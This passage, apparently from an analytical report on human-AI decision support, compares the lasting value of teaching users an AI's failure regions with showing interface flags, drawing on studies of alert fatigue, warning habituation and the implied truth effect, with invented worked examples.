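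Failure regions change a great deal from model to model. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's five regions on the MathCAMPS problems, at most one was still above Stringham and colleagues' threshold for GPT-4o, so at least four of the five lessons would have been out of date. Three Claude models had seven, four and seven regions on the same problems. All of these models are now old, but the results show that a lesson about one model may not hold for another, even from the same developer.

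Guo and colleagues found a more recent example. Three generators from 2020 to 2023 produced mismatched earrings in more than half of their images of people wearing earrings. The researchers found no mismatched pairs in their sample from GPT-5, whose faces more often looked too perfect, so checking earrings would not have helped people recognize those images. Lessons that mixed cues from all five generators also lowered accuracy on single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88% to 81%, while lessons about that generator alone raised it from 89% to 97%. Learning signs that don't apply seems to have been worse than learning nothing, mainly because people began to mistake real photographs for generated ones.

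How often lessons go out of date depends on the product. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, so a lesson about GPT-5's errors could have needed checking twice in four months. A hospital may keep the same version of a classifier for much longer. Some developers also avoid or limit changes to their models for fear of introducing new failures, according to a study cited by Cabrera and colleagues.

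Users can partly adapt without a new lesson. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice got worse while people were using it. Their performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. But this kind of learning depends on early mistakes, which harm the people they affect. Flags go out of date too, and an old flag on a new model misleads everyone who sees it until the developer replaces it.

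### When flags overtake a lesson

An invented example shows how quickly forgetting could reverse the order of the two approaches. Suppose that a user remembers a region straight after the lesson with a probability of 0.9, that this probability decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 days, and that she recognizes a case from a region she remembers 60% of the time. After t days, the lesson alerts her to this share of the cases in the region:

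T(t) = 0.9 × exp(−t/60) × 0.6 = 0.54 × exp(−t/60)

The software matches 90% of the cases correctly, and she heeds half of the flags:

F = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

On the first day, the lesson alerts her to 54% of the cases and flags alert her to 45%. The two are equal when exp(−t/60) = 0.45/0.54, which gives t = 60 × ln(1.2), or about 11 days. After 60 days, the lesson alerts her to 20% of the cases and flags still alert her to 45%. Once she is alerted, her chance of correcting the AI is the same either way, so it doesn't affect when the two are equal.

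The 11-day figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the advantage of Geissler and colleagues' illustrated lesson decayed exponentially, its time constant was about 14 days, and the crossover would come in less than three days. For their text lesson, the same calculation gives a time constant of about 28 days and a crossover after five days. If people forget as little as Guo and colleagues' results suggest, the lesson could stay ahead for months. Forgetting may also slow down after the first weeks, in which case an exponential curve would underestimate how much people remember in later months.

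The assumptions about flags matter just as much. If users heeded 60% of them, flags would work as well as the lesson on the first day and better from then on. If users heeded only 30%, the lesson would work better for about 42 days. The calculation also assumes that users keep heeding flags at the same rate, although alert fatigue may reduce that rate over time.

A lesson can still have a measurable effect long after it has become less effective than flags. Reinheimer and colleagues found that employees still scored better four months after training than they had before it. But a developer choosing between teaching and flags needs to know whether the lesson still works better than flags, which is a harder standard to meet.

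### Refreshers

Users who forget the lesson can be given a refresher, which is a short repetition of it, ideally with a few practice cases. If each refresher in the invented example restores the user's memory to its starting level of 0.9, the lesson alerts her to 54% of cases right after each refresher and to a declining share until the next. Flags alert her to 45% throughout.

| Time between refreshers | Share just before the next one | Average share | Refreshers a year |
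|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 48% | 51% | 52 |
| 11 days | 45% | 49% | 33 |
| 23 days | 37% | 45% | 16 |
| 90 days | 12% | 28% | 4 |
| 180 days | 3% | 17% | 2 |

A refresher every 23 days is enough to match flags on average. At five minutes each, refreshers would take about 80 minutes a year, which is manageable for a clinician who uses the classifier every day but unrealistic for someone who opens a chatbot twice a month. Yearly training, the usual schedule for compulsory courses, would do very little on these assumptions.

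The table probably underestimates how long the effects of later refreshers last, since people tend to forget more slowly after each well-spaced repetition. If every refresher doubled the time constant, a user could stay at or above the level of flags with only five refreshers in the first year, on about days 11, 33, 77, 164 and 339. The doubling is invented, but it illustrates why it would make sense to give refreshers often at first and less often later.

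Evidence from phishing supports refreshers in principle. After the effect of the German programme had worn off, Reinheimer and colleagues tested four kinds of reminder. Those based on videos and interactive examples worked best, and their effect lasted at least another six months. However, Ho and colleagues found that repeating some kinds of lesson was associated with more failures in later tests. Employees who fall for many emails also see more lessons, so this finding alone does not show that repetition does harm, but it does not support the idea that every kind of repetition helps either.

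How soon the first refresher should come is uncertain. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes teaching people to resist misleading AI output by showing them examples of it, cites research on misinformation in which the protection from such lessons weakened after about 13 days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes testing people 7 to 14 days after they practise with an AI, and adding later tests where the skill is for professional use, because a one-week test can't establish an effect over months. It also notes that people who have taken one follow-up test are no longer comparable with people who haven't. An early test may itself serve as a refresher, so a study of retention after six months should include some people who aren't tested before then.

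Flags could remind users of what they were taught, since each one appears with a case from the region it warns about. This is worth testing before relying on it, because help at the moment of decision doesn't always teach. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) describes a four-week study in which a chatbot helped people judge whether news was true. With its help, their accuracy rose by about 21 points on average, but their accuracy on items they judged without it was 15 points lower in the fourth week than at the start. The result may not apply to flags, because a chatbot that argues for an answer gives far more help than a flag, which leaves the judgement to the user.

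Refreshers therefore solve much of the problem of forgetting, provided that users do the exercises. They also help with regions that users rarely encounter, because a practice case can show a failure that users haven't seen in their own work. A fixed schedule doesn't protect against model updates, since a quarterly refresher may leave users with a false lesson for up to three months. When the model changes, the developer has to retest the regions and tell users which old warnings to drop and which new ones to learn.

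## How false alarms and repetition wear flags out

Flags overtake a lesson within days only if users keep heeding them. The last section's comparison assumed that users heed half of them, but that share can fall for two reasons. Users who find that the AI is usually right on flagged cases may stop believing the flags, which is learned distrust. Users may also stop noticing a message they have seen many times, even if it has never been wrong. This weakening response to repetition is called *habituation*.

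False alarms and repetition both lead to alert fatigue, but the remedies differ. A developer can restore trust lost to false alarms only by making the flags more accurate. Habituation depends on how often the same message appears, so it may ease if the message appears less often or looks different. Users may also ignore a flag because they have already dealt with the problem. This isn't fatigue, and they are right to ignore the flag because it is redundant. Studies that only count ignored warnings do not separate these three causes.

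### How often a flag is right

In the worked example, software that flags every case in the region and no others shows 100 flags, 20 of them on errors. Real software makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of the cases in the region and 5% of the cases outside it, and that its mistakes are unrelated to whether the AI is right. On average, the flags would then be distributed as follows.

| | Flags | AI wrong | AI right |
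|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Outside the region | 45 | 1.5 | 43.5 |
| All flags | 135 | 19.5 | 115.5 |

Flag precision is 19.5 out of 135, or about 14%. Six flags in seven are false alarms as far as the user can tell, and more than 60% of the false alarms come from inside the region, where the software matched the case correctly and the AI happened to be right. Better matching can't remove those. With perfect matching, precision depends only on the error ratio e:

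flag precision = e / (1 + e)

At Stringham and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, one flag in three marks an error. Lower thresholds may suit medicine, but they also produce more false alarms, so clinicians would have the least reason to believe each flag.

In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, seven out of ten flags marked actual errors, so people had good reason to keep reading them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people respond to flags that are right only one time in seven.

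Precision falls further when the region is rare. If the region held 10 cases in 1,000 instead of 100, with the same error rates, the same software would flag 9 of them and about 50 others, and only about 6% of the flags would mark errors. A fixed notice under every answer covers all of the AI's errors, but its precision in the original example is only 5%, the AI's overall error rate.

Low precision also makes flags riskier to act on. With 135 flags, a user who corrects 60% of the flagged errors loses the whole benefit once she overturns about 10% of the flagged right answers, down from 15% with perfect matching. She also gets little encouragement to persist, because at 14% precision there is about a one in five chance that ten flags in a row will all fall on right answers.

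### What doctors do with drug alerts

The longest record of people ignoring computer warnings comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about doses, allergies and drugs that interact. The evidence is indirect because the warnings concern the doctor's own order, not an AI's answer. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, confirming the order anyway. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

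A doctor who overrides an alert may have read it, considered it and gone ahead for a good reason. A thesis by van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reprints the review and adds studies from her own hospital in Rotterdam. In two of the reviewed studies, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were judged false. Reviewers in one study agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. In three studies, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts, and most of these events were not preventable.

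Other evidence is less reassuring. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* reports the finding in its title and describes the case of a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to one group of antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts while treating him. When a new allergy was added to his record, they kept giving him an unsuitable drug, and the confusion contributed to his decline before he died. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is the outcome people fear from alert fatigue.

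Van der Sijs's thesis contains a clearer example of learned distrust. One alert was for the combination of two kinds of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and diuretics. The combination is a concern only when a patient already taking a diuretic starts an ACE inhibitor, but the software also showed the alert when the drugs were started in the opposite order, which was more common. So doctors were right to override it most of the time. In a simulation, van der Sijs gave doctors a patient for whom the alert was valid, and most of them handled it incorrectly. She thinks the many justified overrides probably taught them this mistake. That inference is plausible, but the simulation had no comparison group of doctors who had seen only valid alerts.

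Wearable hospital monitors seem to have a similar effect. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and sometimes to switch them off.

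### Separating the number of alerts from their repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied which features of the work were associated with ignored alerts. They analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, so any further fall would have been hard to detect.

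Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments accepted reminders about as often as the rest. But acceptance was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats.

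If the first association is causal, the number of reminders a clinician accepts per visit is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number she gets. This peaks at about three, and someone who gets six would accept fewer in total than someone who gets two. The clinicians typically got 3.2 per visit, so many would already have been past the peak. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and didn't vary the number of reminders. Clinicians with more reminders may have had sicker patients and better reasons to decline. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which fits poorly with the idea of overload.

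Ancker and colleagues regard a repeat as a sign that the alert carries little information, much like a false alarm, rather than treating the finding about repeats as habituation. A doctor who has already decided that a drug suits a patient learns nothing from seeing the same alert at the next renewal. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. Many of these overrides must be sensible, because a patient who has tolerated a combination for a year probably still does.

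Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation itself by following six new reminders from the month of their introduction. If clinicians had grown used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, possibly because many patients have already had the vaccine by late winter. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already see more than 4,000 a year may have stopped looking before the new ones arrived. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% at first to about 35% after 36 weeks.

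Studies also disagree about the effect of alert volume. The 2006 review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, and Ancker and colleagues cite a later study with the same result. But they also cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. The nurses who got more alerts also reported being less vigilant, though such reports can mislead. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff said that useless alerts caused them no fatigue because they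 didn't rely on them. A developer who surveys users about alert fatigue could therefore get the best scores from people who have stopped relying on the flags.

### When false alarms do little harm

Air traffic control software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts in recorded traffic and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence of the "cry wolf" effect the researchers had expected, in which controllers miss true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

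The most likely explanation is that controllers could see the traffic for themselves and tell a false alert from a true one with little effort. The alerts were also right more than half the time. A clinician with a blurred X-ray, by contrast, has no quick way to check the classifier's answer, and her flags are right one time in seven. False alarms probably do the most harm where users can't easily recognize them.

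Browser warnings also vary greatly in how well they work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) draws on data from more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through between 7% and 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the threat. They clicked through 33% of warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Certificate warnings often come from a harmless misconfiguration, so we would expect users to ignore them more often if people learn which warnings to believe. The gap between the browsers may partly reflect repetition, because Chrome warned users again about sites they had chosen to trust, while Firefox remembered their choice by default. The warnings also differed in design, so the figures can't isolate the effect of false alarms or repetition. Both browsers have changed a great deal since 2013.

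Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes as they viewed security warnings over five working days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered partly overnight, but it declined over the week. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones for three weeks and saw warnings about risky permissions, which they heeded much less by the end. In both experiments, warnings whose appearance kept changing lost far less of their effect.

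So habituation can make people heed warnings less within weeks, even though Ancker and colleagues found little sign of it over months. The difference may come from the kind of warning. A phone user who installs many apps sees nearly the same permission warning each time and has little reason to read it again, while a reminder about a vaccine or a blood test concerns a particular patient and asks for a particular action. A flag about blurred images is more like the permission warning if its wording never changes, and more like the reminder if it names the likely mistake in the image at hand.

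### Approval requests in AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have brought a new kind of repeated warning. Many ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that judging a request properly is also unusually demanding, because the user has to keep track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next step could damage, while the agent produces text faster than the user can read it. They recommend interfaces that slow users down at important moments, training in recognizing fatigue, and rotating supervisors.

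This position paper draws on other people's research and self-reports, and does not measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in or how many harmful requests people approve. An approval request also differs from a flag because it appears when an action needs permission, whether or not the agent often gets that kind of action wrong. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one is harmful, their precision is 0.5%, far below that of the flags in the worked example. A developer who knew which actions the agent tends to get wrong could have it request approval only for those, and approve the rest automatically or restrict the agent so that it can do no harm.

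Evidence on flags in other AI products is thin. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that followed the same users for months to see whether they kept heeding flags about an AI's known errors.

### What lower heeding does to the comparison with teaching

In the last section's example, flags begin to outperform the lesson after about 11 days if the user heeds half of them, and after about 42 days if she heeds only 30%. She might heed even fewer. Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as a response is warranted. If she did this with the 135 flags, she would heed 14% of them. The flags would then alert her to fewer than three of the AI's 50 errors, and the lesson would outperform them for about 85 days.

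A gradual decline matters less than a low starting point. Suppose heeding starts at 50% and falls as slowly as the doctors' response to the recruitment alerts, to 35% after 36 weeks. The crossover then comes after 12 days instead of 11, because the effect of the lesson fades much faster than that of the flags. Developers should worry more about launching flags that users have no reason to believe than about good flags slowly losing their effect. A rapid fall, like the one in the phone experiment, would matter more.

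### Showing fewer flags

Cabrera and colleagues advise developers to limit descriptions of an AI's weaknesses to behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, partly to avoid alert fatigue. This leaves some errors unflagged. The table compares four rules for the worked example. The first two rows come from the calculation above. The other two use further invented numbers and assume perfect matching. The third rule flags only the 40 blurriest images, which contain 14 errors. The fourth flags a blurred image only if the classifier reports no disease, which it does for 30 images, wrongly in 8 of them. The last column shows what share of flags the user must heed under each rule to be alerted to as many errors as when she heeds 30% under the first.

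| Rule | Flags | Errors flagged | Flag precision | Errors without a flag | Heeding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region, imperfect matching | 135 | 19.5 | 14% | 30.5 | 30% |
| Region, perfect matching | 100 | 20 | 20% | 30 | 29% |
| Blurriest images only | 40 | 14 | 35% | 36 | 42% |
| "No disease" answers only | 30 | 8 | 27% | 42 | 73% |

Flagging only the blurriest images leaves six more of the region's errors unflagged than perfect matching does. It still works better than the first rule if its higher precision raises the share of flags that users heed from 30% to above 42%, which seems possible.

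The last column counts all errors equally, which makes flagging only the "no disease" answers look much worse. The eight errors among those answers are missed diseases, while the other 12 in the region are diseases the classifier reported by mistake, which further tests will often correct. For missed diseases alone, the narrow rule does as well as the first one at 27% heeding, with about a fifth as many flags. It is therefore the better choice if a missed disease is by far the worse mistake, although patients with false findings face unnecessary tests and worry as a result.

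These figures assume that the developer knows which cases are riskier. Van der Sijs's thesis describes a rule that cut alerts without picking out the riskier cases. Some drugs disturb the heart's electrical rhythm, and combining two of them can be dangerous. After doctors complained of too many alerts about such combinations, the Dutch national drug database limited the alerts to drugs with well-established effects. Van der Sijs applied the new rule to 49 patients whose doctors had overridden the old alert and who had heart recordings from before and after. The rule cut the alerts from 49 to 23 but missed 8 of the 15 patients whose recordings showed a raised risk. The share of alerts that were for patients at risk barely changed, from 31% to 30%, so dropping alerts at random would have done about as well. The rule was based only on the drugs, while much of the risk came from things like age,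 heart disease and kidney function.

Users can't easily tell a developer which flags to drop. Van der Sijs showed 24 frequently overridden alerts to 18 doctors and 6 hospital pharmacists, and asked which ones the hospital could safely turn off. No more than 13 of the 24 respondents agreed to drop any one alert. Six doctors wanted to keep them all, several because they worried about less experienced colleagues. Opinions depended on the work people did. Internists wanted to drop alerts about potassium because they measure it routinely, while surgeons, who don't, wanted to keep them. This suggests showing different flags to different users, but the developer would then need to know which flags each user can do without.

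It is safer to remove flags that a little more information shows to be pointless. Some Dutch hospitals had software that checked which of the two blood pressure drugs a doctor prescribed first, so it could leave out the irrelevant alerts and keep the valid ones. In van der Sijs's hospital, 21% of all overrides were of alerts that depended on prescribing order. The equivalent for the classifier would be a better measure of the kind of blur that causes errors.

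Another option is to stop repeating a flag once a user has overridden it. Ancker and colleagues' data show roughly how many accepted alerts this would lose. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of later repeats for the same patient, so stopping after the first override would lose the 12% they accepted. With drug alerts, it would lose 0.1%. This approach is less suited to an AI's answers because each new image is a new case, and the classifier may be wrong about a patient's blurred image even if it was right about the last one.

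### Grades, reasons and changes in appearance

A developer who doesn't want to drop any flags can grade them by seriousness, so that users can focus on the most serious ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of the most serious overdose alerts and 53% of the milder ones. The same doctors overrode 85% of serious interaction alerts and 93% of milder ones. In another study, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious. When van der Sijs added a seriousness level to the text of interaction alerts, doctors found it useful, but overrides increased. They may have used the level to dismiss the milder alerts faster. Grading is partly meant to allow this, but it also means that users will miss some of the errors behind those alerts.

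Requiring people to give a reason for an override slows them down, but it doesn't ensure that they think. PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarizes a study in which over 70% of overrides concerned critical interactions and 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. The 2026 review on nurses and prescribers describes a newer approach, software that learns how each prescriber responds and hides the alerts she is likely to override. According to the review, learned suppression, graded alerts and required reasons have each proved feasible only in single-site studies. Learned suppression is also risky because if a clinician ignores good flags after tiring of bad ones, the software will learn to hide the good ones too.

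Changing a flag's appearance is the natural remedy for habituation, and Vance and colleagues' results support it. It leaves every error flagged but takes more of the user's time. Suppose a redesign raises the share of the 135 flags that a user heeds from 30% to 50%. She would check about four more answers that were wrong and about 23 more that were right. If the precision stays at 14%, she may learn to distrust the new design as she did the old one. Changing the appearance therefore suits flags that are usually right but that people have stopped noticing.

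Finally, a developer can show the flag to somebody else. Some drugs work poorly if a patient takes them too close together, and van der Sijs's hospital had an alert for this, but doctors mostly overrode it. On eight wards, patients received 56% of these combinations at the wrong times. Van der Sijs's team then explained the problem to doctors and nurses, gave them a table of the correct intervals and pointed out individual mistakes for 24 days. The share fell to 36%, and two years later, without further feedback, it was 39%. Doctors still prescribed most of the combinations wrongly, but nurses corrected the times, apparently with the help of the table, which still hung in many medication rooms. The training and the table reduced errors that the alert had failed to prevent, although the study had no control group and patients still received more than a third of the combinations at the wrong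 times.

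## Whether users stop checking cases that carry no flag

Each way of showing fewer flags leaves more of the AI's errors unflagged. Even with perfect matching, 30 of the 50 errors in the worked example carry no flag, and only the user can catch them. Flags might make her less likely to catch them, because once the interface takes over the work of recognizing failures, she may stop considering whether the AI is wrong.

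This objection contains two claims. The first is that users check unflagged cases less carefully than they would if the interface never showed flags. The second is that users who work with flags don't learn the failure regions themselves, so they can't recognize a blurred image as risky once the flag is gone. Researchers can test the first claim while the flags are on, but the second needs a withdrawal test. In the worked example, the first claim concerns the 30 errors outside the region and the second the 20 inside it.

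### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) reports an experiment in which students watched a simulated production process with the help of a warning light that was more accurate for some of them than for others. They adjusted only partly to the light's accuracy and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results also suggested that people trust a warning system in two different ways, a distinction Meyer developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert appears and *reliance* as the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert appears. Compliance corresponds to heeding a flag. We call the second response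 relying on silence, to distinguish it from reliance on the AI's answers.

An ideal user would base the two responses on different facts. How she treats a flag should depend on flag precision. How she treats a missing flag should depend on how often the AI is wrong when no flag appears. Let w be the AI's overall error rate, k the coverage and r the share of cases that carry a flag. With perfect matching,

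P(wrong | no flag) = w × (1 − k) / (1 − r)

In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 3.3%, of unflagged cases, compared with 5% of all cases if there were no flags. So a missing flag is a reason to trust the AI slightly more, but a user who takes it to mean the AI is right is overreacting.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how closely people come to this ideal. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range (a failure) in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group worked without help. The other groups each had an aid that gave spoken alerts. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told each group in advance what kind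 of mistakes to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. The table shows how often students followed each aid.

| Aid | True alarm | False alarm | Correct silence | Silence during a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| Gives false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Misses failures | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Students whose aid missed some failures hardly relied on the absence of an alarm to rule out a failure. They caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, and they still responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid. But this made them worse at the other task, where their average tracking error was 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with the perfect aid or no aid.

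This shows that people can keep checking when a warning system is silent, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The gauge had failed in 44% of the silent trials, whereas the classifier is wrong on 3.3% of unflagged images. The students also knew that their aid would miss failures, and they found out within 30 seconds whether it had missed one. A clinician who skips the check on a sharp image will usually be right to do so, and she may never hear about any errors she missed.

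The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Instead, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid even then, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think the false alarms may have been so noticeable that students stopped trusting the aid as a whole. Flags with low precision could therefore make users check unflagged cases more. This would be a poor way to keep people alert, because these students were worse at detecting failures than students who had no aid (d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03).

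### What people infer from a missing warning

Fact-checkers face the same problem as the developer, since they can put warnings on only some false stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how these warnings affect belief in the stories that don't carry them. In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on a randomly chosen half of the false headlines, and another group saw no tags. The first group rated 18.7% of the tagged headlines and 22.9% of the untagged false headlines as accurate, while the second group rated 22.0% of the false headlines as accurate. The first group also rated slightly more of the true headlines as accurate, 54.2% compared with 53.0%.

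An increase of 0.9 points is tiny, but with so many participants it was clearly more than chance. The second study used a much more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw the stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. They would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the group without stamps. People seem to notice a missing warning more when the warning is conspicuous.

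The stamps still helped overall, because they covered three-quarters of the false headlines. Across all 16, people would have shared about 21% (0.75 × 16.1 + 0.25 × 36.2), well below 29.8%. If both effects kept their size at lower coverage, the stamps would increase sharing of false headlines overall once they covered less than about 32% of them. This threshold is rough, because sensible readers would infer less from a missing stamp if fact-checkers examined few headlines.

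Some increase in trust was reasonable. Overall, 50% of the headlines were true, but among the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw, 16 (80%) were true. Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that a reader who updates her beliefs correctly will always trust unmarked headlines more when others carry warnings. The effect therefore isn't just carelessness, and telling users to pay attention won't remove it. It appeared in the second study even though the instructions explained that nobody had checked some of the unstamped headlines.

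The comparison with flags is limited because the instructions also said, correctly, that some unstamped headlines had been checked and found to be true. An unflagged answer from the classifier has had no such check, since the software has only found that the image isn't blurred. Users may not know this. In the first study, 21.5% of the participants asked about untagged headlines thought that fact-checkers had verified them, and a clinician could easily make the same mistake about sharp images.

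Adding a second mark solved the problem for headlines. When fact-checked true headlines carried the word "TRUE", people no longer trusted unmarked headlines more, and they were a little less willing to share them than people who saw no stamps. A developer could imitate this by marking the kinds of images on which the classifier has tested well, and leaving unmarked only the kinds that nobody has tested. Clinicians would then have a reason to look closely at an unmarked image. But some of the positive marks would appear on wrong answers, and could increase overreliance on those answers. People's use of the detector jumped when Mozannar and colleagues combined lessons with recommendations, which may have been an example of this.

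A more recent survey found a similar pattern with labels on AI-generated images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on AI-generated images, but in one of these groups some labels were misplaced. The groups with labels did better on false claims with AI-generated images, but worse on true claims with such images. They also did worse on false claims with human-made images (p = 0.002), most of which had no label.

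The researchers had considered a more hopeful possibility, that labels would remind people to think about the truth of every post. But people who saw labels told true claims from false ones slightly less well than people who didn't (d′ of 0.41 compared with 0.47, p = 0.046). These labels were poor guides to truth, because an AI-generated image can accompany a true claim. A flag indicates how likely an error is, so relying on it makes more sense. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that marking some items makes people more careful with the others.

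### Greater reliance on unflagged cases

The most direct evidence on flags about an AI's own errors comes from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. They conclude that people who saw flags relied more on the AI in unflagged cases than people who used the AI without flags, and they call this the more consistent of the flags' two effects. Their explanation, which resembles the implied truth effect, is that the AI looked more reliable on other cases once the flags had gathered most of its errors into a few predictable groups.

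The statistics don't establish this. The researchers compared accuracy on the 20 unflagged cases across three conditions. The table shows how much more accurate people with the AI were than people working alone, with 95% confidence intervals for the two tasks where the paper gives them.

| Task | AI without flags | AI with flags |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 3 to 24 points | 10 to 31 points |
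| Satellite images | 0 to 9 points | 1 to 10 points |

Both groups with the AI beat people working alone, which is unsurprising because the AI was right on 19 of the 20 cases. The claim about flags depends on the difference between the two columns, which was not significant in any task. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, flags seem to have added about 7 points on the reviews and about 1 point on the satellite images. An interval of similar width around the 7-point difference would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 17. Flags may well have increased reliance on the AI in unflagged cases, especially for reviews, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

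If users did stop checking unflagged reviews, they mostly benefited, because accepting more of the AI's answers made them more accurate. The AI was right on 95% of the unflagged reviews, while people working alone got about 56% of all reviews right, so users who overruled the AI on an unflagged review were usually wrong.

The danger is that users will miss an error that carries no flag. Each person saw only one such error in 20 cases, so there were about 25 per condition. Suppose people with the AI alone caught 40% of them and flags cut this to 20%. The standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, so even a drop that large would probably have looked like chance. Accuracy across all 20 cases would have fallen by only one point, and a small rise in reliance on the AI in the other 19 would have hidden that.

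People in the experiment also had good reason to trust the AI when no flag appeared, because flags covered seven of its eight errors. In real use, flags probably cover between 10% and 40% of errors, so the same trust would be much less justified.

### How much checking users can afford to lose

An invented example shows when a decline in checking would cancel the benefit of flags. Without flags, a user catches 20% of the AI's 50 errors, or 10 of them. With flags, she catches 45% of the errors inside the region. The question is how far her catches outside the region can fall before she is back to 10. Let u be the share she catches without flags, f the share she catches inside the region with them, and k the coverage. She breaks even when her catch rate outside has fallen by

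k × (f − u) / (1 − k)

| Coverage | Errors inside | Extra catches inside | Errors outside | Catch rate outside at which the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.25 | 45 | 17% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 3.1 | 37.5 | 12% |
| 40% | 20 | 5 | 30 | 3% |

If flags cover 40% of the AI's errors, they are worth having unless the user almost stops catching unflagged errors. Above about 44% coverage, they would help even if she caught no unflagged errors at all. At 10% coverage, the gain disappears if the share of unflagged errors she catches falls from 20% to 17%, because most errors carry no flag and she has to catch them by checking on her own. GPT-4o's coverage on school mathematics was close to 10%.

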